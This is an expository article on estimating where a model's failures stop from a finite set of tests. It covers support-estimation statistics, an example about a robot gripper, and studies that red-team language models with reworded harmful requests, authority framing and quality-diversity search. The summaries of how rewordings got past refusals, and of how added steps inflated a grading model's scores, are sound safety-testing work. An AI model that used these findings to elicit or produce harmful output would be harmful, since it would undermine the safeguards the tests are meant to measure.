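# Estimating a model's failure boundary from a finite set of tested inputs

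## What a failure boundary is and which side of it tests reveal

A model's failure boundary separates the inputs on which it fails from those on which it does not. Testers cannot observe this boundary directly, so they try a finite number of inputs, record which ones fail, and infer from the results where the failures stop. Statisticians have studied the same problem since the early 1960s as support estimation, which means recovering the outline of a region from random points inside it. Their results also apply to testing AI systems, including the finding that the simplest estimates place the boundary too far inside the failure region, which makes the region look smaller than it is.

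The input space is the set of all inputs a model could receive, described by coordinates the tester chooses, such as the weight of an object or the length of a prompt. The failure criterion is the rule, threshold included, that decides whether a response counts as a failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses an evaluation function to score each run of a system and counts the run as a failure when its score reaches a fixed threshold. For a controller that has to keep a pendulum upright, the score can be the pendulum's angle from the vertical. The failure region is the set of inputs that fail, and the failure boundary is the edge of that region. A stricter threshold gives a different region and boundary, so a model's failure boundary is defined only for a particular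 criterion.

Software testers have used much the same vocabulary for decades. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure region as a cluster of inputs that make a program fail, and cites several independent studies that found such inputs tend to cluster. The clusters usually form blocks or strips in the input space and less often isolated points. Clustering matters because a boundary is worth estimating only if most inputs near a failing one also fail.

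### The gripper

Most of what follows uses the example of a robot gripper that drops an object whenever the friction between the object and its fingers is below 0.40. The testers do not know this threshold. They run ten tests, each at a friction value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The gripper drops the object at 0.07, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33, and holds it at 0.47, 0.52, 0.61, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.94. The failure region runs from 0 to 0.40, and the failure boundary is the point 0.40. The outermost of the four observed failures is at 0.33.

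Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran 20,000 simulated pick-and-place attempts with a two-fingered robot arm while varying friction, mass and six other conditions. Success rose gradually, from under 10% at a friction of 0.05 to over 70% above 0.8, so Kim had to choose a success rate to mark the boundary and chose 50%. For a 0.1 kg object, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a friction of about 0.43. For a 1.0 kg object, Kim's text gives 0.62, but the published equation gives 0.82. Either way, a heavier object needs more friction, so a single threshold like 0.40 is a simplification that holds only while the other conditions stay fixed.

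### Failing tests as a sample from the failure region

The link to statistics comes from looking at the failing tests alone. The testers drew their inputs from a known distribution, and the failure criterion then acted as a filter that kept some draws and discarded the rest. What remains is a random sample from the original distribution restricted to the failure region. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write the distribution of the failing inputs as

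$$p_F(x) = \frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\mu}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution that the tests come from, $f(x)$ is 1 if input $x$ fails and 0 if it does not, and $\mu$ is the total probability of failure. Dividing by $\mu$ makes the density of failing tests integrate to one. For the gripper, $p(x)$ is 1 between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is 0.40. The failing tests therefore have a density of 1/0.40 = 2.5 between 0 and 0.40 and zero beyond, so they are uniform draws from the interval that the testers want to know.

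The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that contains all its probability. It can include values that no draw has landed on yet. For a one-dimensional quantity, the endpoint is the largest value it can take. In the example, the support of the failing tests is the interval from 0 to 0.40, and its endpoint, 0.40, is the failure boundary. Finding the boundary therefore means estimating the endpoint of a distribution from a handful of draws.

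The failing tests can only trace the part of the failure region that the test distribution reaches. If the testers had drawn friction between 0 and 0.30, every test would have failed, and the endpoint of the sample would have been 0.30, a limit set by the testers and unrelated to the gripper. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021), which estimates the set of states a system can reach, states formally that sampling must have a positive chance of landing arbitrarily close to any point on the true boundary.

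The filter also makes the number of failures random. Ten tests of the gripper produce four failures on average, but another ten might produce two or seven. Girard and Jacob (2004), in *Extreme values and kernel estimates of point processes boundaries*, discuss a medical example in which a contrast agent spreads through the whole brain but the scan shows only the bleeding, with the healthy tissue acting as a mask. Because the number of visible points is no longer fixed, they model the points as a Poisson process, a standard description of points that occur at random and in random number. A set of failing tests is the same kind of object, with the passed tests hidden.

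### Why the estimated edge falls short

Estimating the gripper's failure boundary as the largest friction at which it dropped the object gives 0.33, which is below the true boundary of 0.40. This estimate can never be too high, because no true failure lies above 0.40, and it is exact only if a test lands on the boundary. Another ten tests might give an estimate of 0.38 or 0.25, but they could not give 0.43.

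Bias is the average gap between an estimate and the truth if one could repeat the whole round of testing again and again. Most statistical estimates err in both directions, and the errors roughly cancel over many repetitions, so bias can be small even when individual estimates vary widely. In the gripper tests, the errors can't cancel because the largest failing value always falls below the true boundary of 0.40. More tests bring it closer to 0.40, since some draws will fall nearer the edge, but it remains too low. This tendency is the inward bias, which statisticians call negative bias, and a short formula relates its size to the number of failures.

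With two or more coordinates, the counterpart of the largest value is often the convex hull, the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains all the points. If the failing inputs were nails in a board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal density support* (2013) calls the hull "quite a natural estimator" for a support that is itself convex. Huang and colleagues illustrate what the hull misses with a circular failure region. Four failing inputs evenly spaced on the circle's rim give a square that covers 64% of its area, and six give a hexagon that covers 83%. These examples favor the hull because every point sits exactly on the boundary, while random tests would mostly fall well inside it.

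The one-sided pattern can break for two reasons. First, if the failure region is not convex, the hull stretches across the dents and includes inputs that do not fail. *Recovering the shape of a point cloud in the plane* (2011) warns of "considerable errors" from using a hull in that situation. Second, a judge, the person or model that scores responses, can wrongly mark a good response as a failure, which can place a "failing" input beyond the real edge.

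### Which way the error hurts

Whether an inward error is dangerous depends on which region the tester is drawing. Suppose the operator of the gripper takes 0.33 as the boundary and lets the robot handle anything with more friction than that. The robot then drops objects between 0.33 and 0.40, which the operator wrongly believed were safe because the estimated failure region was too small. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) likewise treat underestimates as the errors to worry about when forecasting how likely a model's worst prompts are to produce harm, because they give developers "a false sense of security".

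Now suppose the operator works from the successes and allows only friction of 0.47 or more, the lowest value at which the gripper held. This estimate also stops short of the edge, but from the safe side. The robot turns away objects between 0.40 and 0.47 that it could have carried, which loses some business but breaks nothing. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, build a method on this asymmetry. They collect examples of safe behaviour, for instance from drivers with different routes and habits, describe each by a list of average features, and take the convex hull of the resulting points. In their setting the true safe set is convex, so everything in the hull is safe. They also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

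Drawing a tight outline around tested inputs is cautious when those inputs are safe but reckless when they are failures, because any untested failures outside the outline are then counted as safe. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, mostly produces failures, so a tight outline around its results underestimates the failure region.

Failures can also lie above the boundary. In *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (2026), a robot that slides objects across the floor failed on 0.5% of them when the friction force was under 90 newtons and on 64–88% when it was above 120. A tester who took the smallest failing force as the boundary would tend to set it too high, so the estimate would still fall inside the failure region.

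### When the same input sometimes fails

Unlike the gripper in the example, which always does the same thing at the same friction, a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, because it draws each word at random from a set of likely ones. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the response is. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels in different runs, for example a refusal in one and a full answer in another. With only one response per prompt, chance would have determined which side of the boundary many of these prompts appeared to be on.

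The chance of failure for a given prompt stays fixed. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled response shows the behaviour in question. A language model's failure region is then the set of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, and the failure boundary is where the probability crosses that level. Kim's 50% is one such level. For instructions on making a poison gas, a developer might want a level of 1% or far less.

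With only a few responses per prompt, a tester can misclassify prompts on either side of this boundary. If the boundary is set at an elicitation probability of 1%, a prompt right at that level will produce five responses without a failure 95% of the time, and even 150 without a failure 22% of the time, so prompts inside the failure region can easily look safe. But a prompt outside the region, with an elicitation probability of 0.5%, will fail at least once in 150 responses more often than not. A single observed failure proves that the gripper's boundary is higher than the friction in that test, whereas for a language model it proves only that the elicitation probability is above zero. The inward argument therefore applies cleanly to a language model only once the tester has a decent estimate of that probability.

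### Edge, size and probability

A tester measuring how bad a failure is may want to know where the boundary is, how large the failure region is, or how likely an input is to fall in that region. In the gripper example, all three answers are 0.40, but only because the tests are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. If the same gripper is used in a warehouse where only 2% of the objects have friction below 0.40, the boundary is still at 0.40 and the failure region still covers 40% of the range, but the gripper drops only 2% of the objects.

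Software testing mostly measures the size of the failure region. Huang and colleagues define the failure rate as the number of failing inputs divided by the number of possible inputs, and distinguish it from the failure pattern, which covers the region's shape and orientation. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) notes that both are fixed before testing starts, though unknown. Safety engineers more often use the probability of failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines it as the long-run share of incorrect responses when inputs arrive as they do in real use. The distribution of those inputs is called the deployment distribution, and because it can differ between places, the same model can have a different failure probability in each place it is deployed.

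A test can estimate a model's failure rate accurately and still miss many of the prompts that can fail. The best evidence for this is from Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through Qwen 2.5 7B, first with five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. With Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the probability of failure on these prompts, but they undercounted the prompts that could fail by half or more.

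Sound tests can answer one question well and another poorly. *Where World Models Break* (2026) describes a search for situations in which a model that predicts how a scene will unfold is badly wrong, and cautions that the resulting collection does not estimate how common such errors are in deployment. The rate at which a targeted search finds failures depends on how it searches. Estimating a region's edge and estimating its size also need separate treatment. According to *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017), the best available estimate of a region does not necessarily give the best available estimate of its volume. This could happen with a convex hull because the slivers it misses around the edge may each be thin, but every one makes the volume estimate too small, so the errors add up.

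How much a test contributes also depends on the target. The gripper's drop at 0.07 counts as much as its drop at 0.33 toward the probability of failure, but it adds almost nothing to an estimate of the edge once the testers have seen the drop at 0.33. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (2026) notes that many points in a random sample lie far from the boundary and carry little information about its shape. A large test set can therefore give a failure rate accurate to a fraction of a percent while the estimated position of the edge still depends on a few inputs that happened to fall near it.

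## Choosing input coordinates and a failure criterion

The gripper's failure region has an edge because friction is a number, so testers can look between the drop at 0.33 and the hold at 0.47 for the value where the drops stop. Prompts are strings of separate symbols with nothing halfway between them, so the prompts on which a model fails form a long list with no edge. To get a boundary, a tester first has to give every prompt a position, meaning one or more numbers, and the shape of the failure region depends on which numbers the tester chooses.

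### Settings, scores and embeddings

Simulator parameters are the easiest coordinates to work with because they are the input itself. Setting the friction to 0.33 and the mass to 0.1 kg creates exactly that situation, and the tester can then change the values slightly in any direction and test again. The order of the values and the distance between them are both meaningful. The coordinates omit only what the simulator holds fixed or doesn't model, such as wear on the gripper's fingers.

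Language models can also take exact numeric coordinates as input, but this does not guarantee a smooth boundary. *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave six models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, 128 labeled points in a plane and had them classify further points. A straight line could separate the two classes in the examples, but none of the models produced a smooth boundary, and the boundaries differed a lot between models. These models are small and old by now.

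Most prompts have no numerical coordinates, so testers often use scored descriptors. A scored descriptor is a property, such as how indirect a request is, that a person or another language model rates on a scale. Each axis is a named property, so a developer can see from the resulting map which kinds of prompt cause failures. The map leaves out any property that nobody scored. Distances are also less reliable than in a simulator, because a step from 0.2 to 0.3 in indirectness need not be as big as one from 0.7 to 0.8.

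With an embedding, nobody has to choose the properties in advance. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a trained network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. The individual numbers don't correspond to named properties, so a failure boundary in this space is hard to describe. Many points in the space also correspond to no prompt. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings for one step of a larger search, which picks a point between the embeddings of two prompts and then has to turn it back into text. Embeddings can also place prompts very close together even when a model treats them differently. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) reviews several studies in which punctuation or layout alone changed a model's output, and such changes barely affect a text's meaning.

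### Same coordinates, different behaviour

Suppose testers record friction but not mass, and the objects vary in mass. Heavier objects needed more friction in Kim's simulations, so at a friction of 0.50 the arm would usually hold a light object and usually drop a heavy one, although both have the same recorded coordinate. A plot of friction alone would show both drops and holds between the failure boundary for light objects and the one for heavy objects.

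Heverin's experiment shows the same effect with prompts. It started from harmful requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, and reworded each one 25 times in five ways, such as giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical. The type of rewording had only a weak effect on whether the model complied, and the content of the request mattered much more. GPT-4.1 gave a full or partial answer in 24% of the runs that asked for ransomware text, 9.3% of those that asked for keylogging code, and none of those that asked for malware code. For GPT-4o the figures were 16%, 6.7% and zero. A map with coordinates for phrasing alone would put a request for a ransom note and a request for malware at the same point.

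Missing coordinates also weaken test suites for AI agents. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, had a language model write 90 test scenarios for an airline's customer-service agent, one for each combination of 30 requirements and three kinds of scenario. Yadav then deliberately broke the agent in seven ways. One change deleted the rule on cancelling within 24 hours. None of the scenarios covered that rule, even though there was one for every combination. Another change made the agent hand every customer over to a human. In a retail version of the experiment, Yadav's tracing linked none of the 48 hand-written tasks to this change, yet the pass rate on them fell by 17 percentage points.

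Yadav recommends choosing coordinates that match the ways the system can break, such as whether a conversation ends in a handover. This helps when checking a test suite, but such a coordinate depends on the agent's behaviour, so a tester has to run an input to find its value. To predict failure on untested inputs, a tester needs coordinates that are known before the run.

### A map with two axes

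Munshi and colleagues built the most detailed map of this kind. They used a language model to score each prompt from 0 to 1 on two descriptors. Query indirection is 0 for a direct request and 1 for a heavily metaphorical or hypothetical one. Authority framing is 0 for a prompt that claims no authority and 1 for one written as if by an administrator or expert. A 25 by 25 grid divides the square formed by the two scores into 625 cells.

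Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate each response in ten categories of harm. The highest category score, between 0 and 1, is the prompt's Alignment Deviation, and a cell counts as failing if its score is above 0.5. The search method, MAP-Elites, keeps the highest-scoring prompt found so far in each cell. It repeatedly picks one of these prompts, alters it, tests the result, and stores it if it lands in an empty cell or scores higher than the prompt already there. Munshi and colleagues gave MAP-Elites and each comparison method 15,000 queries per model.

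| Target model | Random search: share of cells filled | Guided search: share of cells filled | Failing cells in guided search | Mean score | Peak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.28% | 63.04% (394 cells) | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.80% | 36.32% (227 cells) | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.96% | 72.32% (452 cells) | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

On Llama-3-8B, guided search filled twelve times as many cells as random search, but the share of filled cells that failed hardly changed (370 of 394 for guided search and 30 of 33 for random search). Random prompts bunch together in a small part of the grid, so even 15,000 of them leave most of it untested. A method in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt filled nearly as many cells as guided search (61.44% of the grid), and 291 of them failed. The paper's entry for a gradient-based attack cannot be right,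 because it reports 7.20% of cells filled, which is 45, but 173 failing cells.

GPT-OSS-20B produced a fragmented map, with failing cells scattered among safe ones. Munshi and colleagues infer that small changes to a prompt can flip this model between safe and unsafe behaviour. They may be right, but neither axis records what the prompt asks for, so neighbouring cells can hold requests for different things. The map could therefore look fragmented even if each topic had a simple boundary, just as drops and holds mix when nobody records the mass. All three maps also have narrow bands at certain levels of authority, which Munshi and colleagues attribute to thresholds in how models recognise authority. The bands could also come from the scoring, since a language model's scores determined where the prompts for all three models were placed, and it may have given round numbers more often, for example.

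### What empty and filled cells mean

An empty cell means the search stored no prompt there, which is not evidence that the model is safe there. The coordinates depend only on the prompt, so apart from scoring noise, a prompt that fills a cell on Llama-3-8B would fall in the same cell on GPT-OSS-20B. The gap between 63% and 36% therefore comes from differences in how the search went on each model. The prompt-rewriting method filled 395 cells on GPT-OSS-20B, so prompts exist for at least 168 of the cells that the guided search left empty.

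Filled cells are uncertain too, because each one records only the worst prompt found. Most prompts in a failing cell might be harmless, and a passing cell might fail with more tests. Shihab and Afrin (2026) use the same kind of search in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* to test models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. They note that two inputs in one cell can differ widely in meaning, and that the worst result found in a cell is only a lower bound on how bad results there can get.

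They also show why the percentage of cells covered is a poor measure of safety: even when few cells remain, one of them can be the worst. They built a 24 by 24 grid in which they knew the severity of every cell, with the worst set to 1, and counted each cell as repaired once the search had reached it. The worst remaining severity was 0.95 when the search had covered 55% of the cells, still 0.95 at 82%, and 0.62 at 96%.

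A guarantee about untested inputs needs an assumption about how fast behaviour changes with distance. Shihab and Afrin prove that if every possible attack lies within a distance $r$ of a tested one, if severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and if no tested attack has a severity above $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{worst severity} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

The distance between two prompts has to reflect everything that affects the outcome, including the underlying request. The two axes in *Manifold of Failure* would not meet this requirement, because two prompts can be at distance zero and still contain different requests.

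### The score that stops at 0.50

GPT-5-Mini had no failing cell, and its peak score was exactly 0.50 under the guided search and both prompt-rewriting methods. Munshi and colleagues take this as a sign of strong alignment. The same judges gave the other two models scores of up to 1.00, which lends some support to that reading.

The number is suspicious, though, because three different search methods would normally stop at three different peaks, and a model that refuses nearly everything should average close to 0 rather than 0.47. Scores that cluster just below a limit suggest that the scale has a step there.

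Each judge gives a verdict of safe or unsafe and a confidence score, and some ways of combining the two would create such a step. Suppose the final score were the average of the verdict (0 for safe, 1 for unsafe) and the judge's confidence in that verdict. A response that both judges called safe could then never score above 0.50, and a refusal that they called safe with full confidence would score exactly 0.50. This conjecture about the scoring would explain both the ceiling and the high average, but it fits less well with the scores near 0 on parts of the GPT-OSS-20B map.

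On GPT-OSS-20B, the gradient-based attack also peaked at exactly 0.50 and found no failing cell, while three other methods reached 1.00. So a ceiling of 0.50 can mean that the attack was weak. Every method peaked at 0.50 on GPT-5-Mini, which is decent evidence that the model resisted these particular attacks but poor evidence that its responses were moderately harmful, even though a score of 0.50 might suggest that.

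The number of failures also depends on the threshold. Only scores above 0.5 count as failures, so a score of 0.50 counts as safe. With an average of 0.47 and no score above 0.50, at least seven in ten of the filled cells must score above 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would therefore raise the number of failures on the map from zero to more than 300. Having the same judges score some plain refusals would show what a safe response scores, and a tester could then set the threshold above that.

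### How the criterion moves the boundary

The results of other studies also depend heavily on the failure criterion, even when judges make no mistakes. In Larsen's experiment, an average of 24.9% of prompts received more than one label when the labels were refusal, partial answer and full answer. Counting partial answers as full answers lowers that figure to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowers it to 11.4%.

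The failure criterion can change which model looks better. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then compared the predictions with the models' actual responses. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted its own behavior correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's was 79.7%.

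Shihab and Afrin count a failure when an edit makes a correct solution wrong but raises the grading model's score. On one grading model, the largest such rise was only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so requiring a rise of at least 0.01 would remove all its failures. The number of failures also depended on how the scores for individual steps were combined. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 failures when the steps' average score was used but only one when the lowest was used, because adding confident-sounding steps can raise the average but not the lowest score.

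An automatic check may also miss a failure that a reader would notice. When Yadav made the retail agent hand every customer to a human, a check of the final database state showed no drop in the pass rate, since doing nothing leaves the database in the right state in some scenarios. A judge model that read the transcripts found a drop of 20 points. Yadav also set the threshold for a detectable drop at 10 points before the tests, and reported what would change at other values. This makes it harder to choose a threshold afterwards to get the result one wants.

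### Sharp but irregular

Two findings from 2026 seem to conflict on how clear-cut refusals are. In Heverin's study, GPT-4o refused 95.63% of the reworded prompts and GPT-4.1 refused 94.72%. Yet 27.7% of the original prompts for GPT-4o, and 31.8% for GPT-4.1, had at least one rewording that the model answered fully or partly. Gondil found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models almost always comply or almost always refuse, with sharp transitions between the two.

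Gondil found no refusal rates in the middle of the range, partly because each request came in only three wordings with one response to each, so the rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. A request that a model really refuses half the time would get the same result for all three wordings in a quarter of cases, and would otherwise land on 33% or 67%. The number of requests with mixed results is more informative. Out of 300 requests, it was 18 (6%) for Llama 3.1 405B, 32 to 38 for the two Claude models and 75 (25%) for GPT-5.2.

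Larsen's data is a better test because every prompt had 20 responses from each model. For 7.9% of prompts, the most common label covered only 40–60% of the responses. Few prompts therefore fall in the middle, and most that do are copyright requests. The most common label covered 57% of the responses on average across 112 copyright prompts, compared with 99% across 15 prompts about self-harm.

The failures in Heverin's tests were also concentrated in a minority of the original prompts. If every rewording had the same 4.4% chance of getting past GPT-4o, about two-thirds of the original prompts would have had at least one failure in 25 tries, because $1 - 0.956^{25} \approx 0.67$. Only 27.7% did, averaging about four failures each.

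The two findings are compatible because a boundary can be both sharp and irregular. It is sharp if the elicitation probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 over a short distance, so that few prompts fall in between. It is irregular if it winds through the input space, so that different small changes to the same prompt can land on either side.

If four of 25 rewordings of a prompt fail, the boundary could be sharp but irregular, with those four failing every time and the other 21 never failing, or it could be blurred, with every rewording failing 16% of the time. Heverin collected one response per rewording, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but 20 responses per rewording would be. Testers should spend their budget on more prompts if the boundary is irregular and on more responses to each prompt if it is blurred.

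### A boundary defined without coordinates

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, define a language model's decision boundary directly from its output probabilities. They treat every possible response as a separate class. A prompt $x$ lies on the boundary when its two most probable responses tie, meaning that there are two different responses $y_v$ and $y_w$ with

$$P(y_v \mid x) = P(y_w \mid x) \ge P(y_u \mid x) \quad \text{for every other response } y_u$$

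To measure how far a prompt is from a tie, they use the decision potential

$$\Phi(x) = \big(\log P(y_1 \mid x) - \log P(y_2 \mid x)\big)^2$$

where $y_1$ is the most probable response and $y_2$ the runner-up. The potential is zero at a tie and grows as the first response pulls ahead. Since prompts are discrete, an exact tie may be rare, and in practice the boundary is where the potential comes close to zero.

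Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model. At each step, Qwen-3 8B generates one of 151,936 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a response can contain up to 32,768 tokens, so there are about $10^{169{,}790}$ possible responses. Liang and colleagues therefore sample $K$ responses and compare the two most probable ones in the sample. The result is exact if the sample contains the two most probable of all possible responses. By their bound, 95% confidence requires $K$ to be at least about 3.7 divided by the probability of the second most probable response. If that probability is 0.5%, $K$ must be at least 738.

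Even the most probable long response can be so unlikely that no sample of realistic size would contain it, so Liang and colleagues suggest looking at long responses one token at a time. The estimates can also be rough. With 10,000 samples, the error in the potential was below 64 with 90% confidence, measured against a reference that used only 20,000 samples. If a prompt's two responses were equally probable, an error of 64 would make one look almost 3,000 times as probable as the other.

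This decision boundary also differs from a failure boundary. Two refusals with slightly different wording count as different responses, so a prompt where they tie is on the decision boundary even though both are safe. As Liang and colleagues define it, a low potential only means that two responses are nearly tied, and one of them could be harmful. Yet they interpret the broad areas of low potential they find on harmful prompts after safety training as areas where the model strongly favours refusal. A prompt can also be far from the decision boundary and still produce harmful responses 1% of the time, if one refusal is much more likely than any other response. The two boundaries coincide only if the tester groups all responses into failing and safe ones and sets the failure level at an elicitation probability of 50%.

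## Estimating a single edge from the largest failing values

When the inputs have a single coordinate, such as the gripper's friction, a short calculation gives how far the largest failing value is below the failure boundary on average.

Suppose $n$ failures fall uniformly at random between 0 and the true edge $\theta$. Each one lies below a value $m$ with probability $m/\theta$, so the probability that all of them do is

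$$P(\text{largest} \le m) = \left(\frac{m}{\theta}\right)^n$$

The mean of this distribution is $n\theta/(n+1)$, so the largest failing value falls short of $\theta$ by $\theta/(n+1)$ on average. The $n$ failures cut the interval from 0 to $\theta$ into $n+1$ gaps with the same average length, and the last gap lies between the largest failure and the edge. With nine gripper failures the gaps average 0.04, so the largest failing friction averages 0.36, below the edge at 0.40. With four failures it averages 0.32, so the testers' 0.33 was a typical result.

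The same error affects classifiers. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) study classifiers that must almost never miss a positive case, such as a cancer. They point out that a cut-off placed at the most extreme positive case in the training data can miss more new positive cases than one would expect from those data.

### Corrections for evenly spread failures

Multiplying the largest value by $(n+1)/n$ removes the bias. For the gripper's four failures, this gives 0.33 × 5/4 = 0.41. With nine failures, the corrected estimate is too high 61% of the time, but never by more than 0.044, while its less frequent underestimates can be much larger. The correction is still worth making because it reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.054 to 0.040.

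In the Second World War, the Allies used a whole-number version of this correction to work out how many tanks Germany was building. Tank parts carried consecutive serial numbers, so the highest number on a captured tank was a lower limit on the total. If $n$ captured tanks have a highest serial number of $m$, the estimate of the total is

$$\hat N = m + \frac{m}{n} - 1$$

Four tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60 give an estimate of 74 tanks in total. For August 1942, the serial numbers gave an estimate of 327 tanks produced, while conventional intelligence gave 1,550. German records later showed 342.

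*Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) uses the slightly larger factor $n/(n-1)$, which gives 80 for the same four tanks. Its general method is to remove each observation in turn and check whether it falls within the range of the others. Only the largest serial number falls outside, so the observed range should cover about $(n-1)/n$ of the total. The two factors are nearly equal when $n$ is large. The argument requires independent draws from one distribution, which testers do not have if they use earlier results to choose their next inputs.

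Scaling the largest value also requires knowing where the failures begin. If the gripper failed only between 0.20 and 0.40, multiplying by $(n+1)/n$ would also stretch the empty part below 0.20 and make the estimate too high. Robson and Whitlock's two-point estimator, published in 1964, avoids this by adding the gap between the two largest values to the largest value. On average, that gap is as long as the unseen gap between the largest value and the edge. For the gripper, the estimate is 0.33 + (0.33 − 0.22) = 0.44.

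A single gap is a noisy measurement, however. Wang, Peng and colleagues, in *Maximum Penalized Likelihood Estimation for the Endpoint and Exponent of a Distribution*, give the two-point estimator's mean squared error for uniform draws as $2\theta^2/((n+1)(n+2))$. The uncorrected largest value has exactly the same mean squared error, so the two-point estimator removes the bias without making the estimate any more accurate. Using more of the top values helps. If $X_{(1)}$ is the largest failing value, $X_{(2)}$ the second largest and so on, Wang and colleagues' estimator for the uniform case is

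$$\hat\theta = X_{(1)} + \frac{X_{(1)} - X_{(k+1)}}{k+1}$$

Its mean squared error approaches half that of the two-point estimator as $k$ grows. With $k = 3$, the gripper's failures give 0.395.

### Failures that thin out towards the edge

All these corrections assume that failures are as common just inside the edge as elsewhere. The probability that a failing value lies within a small distance $d$ of the edge is proportional to $d^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the edge exponent. The assumption holds when $\alpha = 1$, and halving $d$ then halves the probability. When $\alpha$ is above 1, failures thin out toward the edge, and halving $d$ reduces the probability to a quarter if $\alpha = 2$ and an eighth if $\alpha = 3$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, failures become more common toward the edge.

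A simple model with this property is $P(X > x) = (1 - x/\theta)^\alpha$ for values between 0 and $\theta$. In this model, $(1 - X/\theta)^\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the largest failing value corresponds to the smallest of $n$ uniform numbers. The expected shortfall is therefore

$$E[\theta - X_{(1)}] = \theta\,\frac{\Gamma(1+1/\alpha)\,\Gamma(n+1)}{\Gamma(n+1+1/\alpha)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For $\alpha = 1$ the formula reduces to $\theta/(n+1)$.

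| Edge exponent | Mean shortfall with 100 failures | Failures needed for a mean shortfall of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% of $\theta$ | 99 |
| 2 | 8.8% of $\theta$ | about 7,900 |
| 3 | 19.2% of $\theta$ | about 710,000 |

For large $n$ the shortfall is close to $\theta\,\Gamma(1+1/\alpha)\,n^{-1/\alpha}$, so halving it takes $2^\alpha$ times as many failures. Daouia, Florens and Simar (2010) prove the same rate in *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* for a harder problem in which the edge varies with a second input.

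Thinning is normal when failure is probabilistic, because the density of failing tests is proportional to the density of all tests multiplied by the chance of failure. Suppose the gripper's chance of dropping an object falls in a straight line from 1 at zero friction to 0 at a friction of 0.40. Tests spread evenly over that range then produce failures with $\alpha = 2$. If the chance is instead proportional to the square of the distance to the edge, $\alpha$ is 3. In Kim's simulations the success rate rose gradually over the whole range of friction, so sharp edges may be the exception.

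An unrecorded coordinate has the same effect, even when each object has a sharp threshold. Suppose mass is unrecorded and the threshold, which depends on it, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.30 and 0.50. Half the objects fall at a friction of 0.40, and one in twenty fall at 0.49. The share that fall decreases linearly to zero at 0.50, which again gives $\alpha = 2$.

Probabilistic failure also changes what the largest failing value estimates. In the straight-line example, the endpoint of the failing values is 0.40, where the chance of a drop reaches zero. A tester who places the failure boundary at a 50% chance of failure needs to estimate 0.20 instead, and a quarter of all failures lie above that. To use endpoint methods for the 50% boundary, the tester would have to run each input many times and keep only the inputs that fail more than half the time. Some failure curves never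 reach zero, in which case the endpoint of the failing values is the limit of the tested range.

### What a correction costs

A correction designed for $\alpha = 1$ recovers only part of the shortfall when the failures thin out near the edge. The figures below are percentages of $\theta$ for 100 failures with a true exponent of 2. The "gap" is the distance between the two largest values.

| Estimate | Mean error | Typical error | Share of estimates above the edge |
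|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | −8.8% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Largest value × 101/100 | −7.9% | 9.2% | 1% |
| Largest value + one gap | −4.4% | 8.1% | 25% |
| Largest value + two gaps | 0% | 10.0% | 44% |

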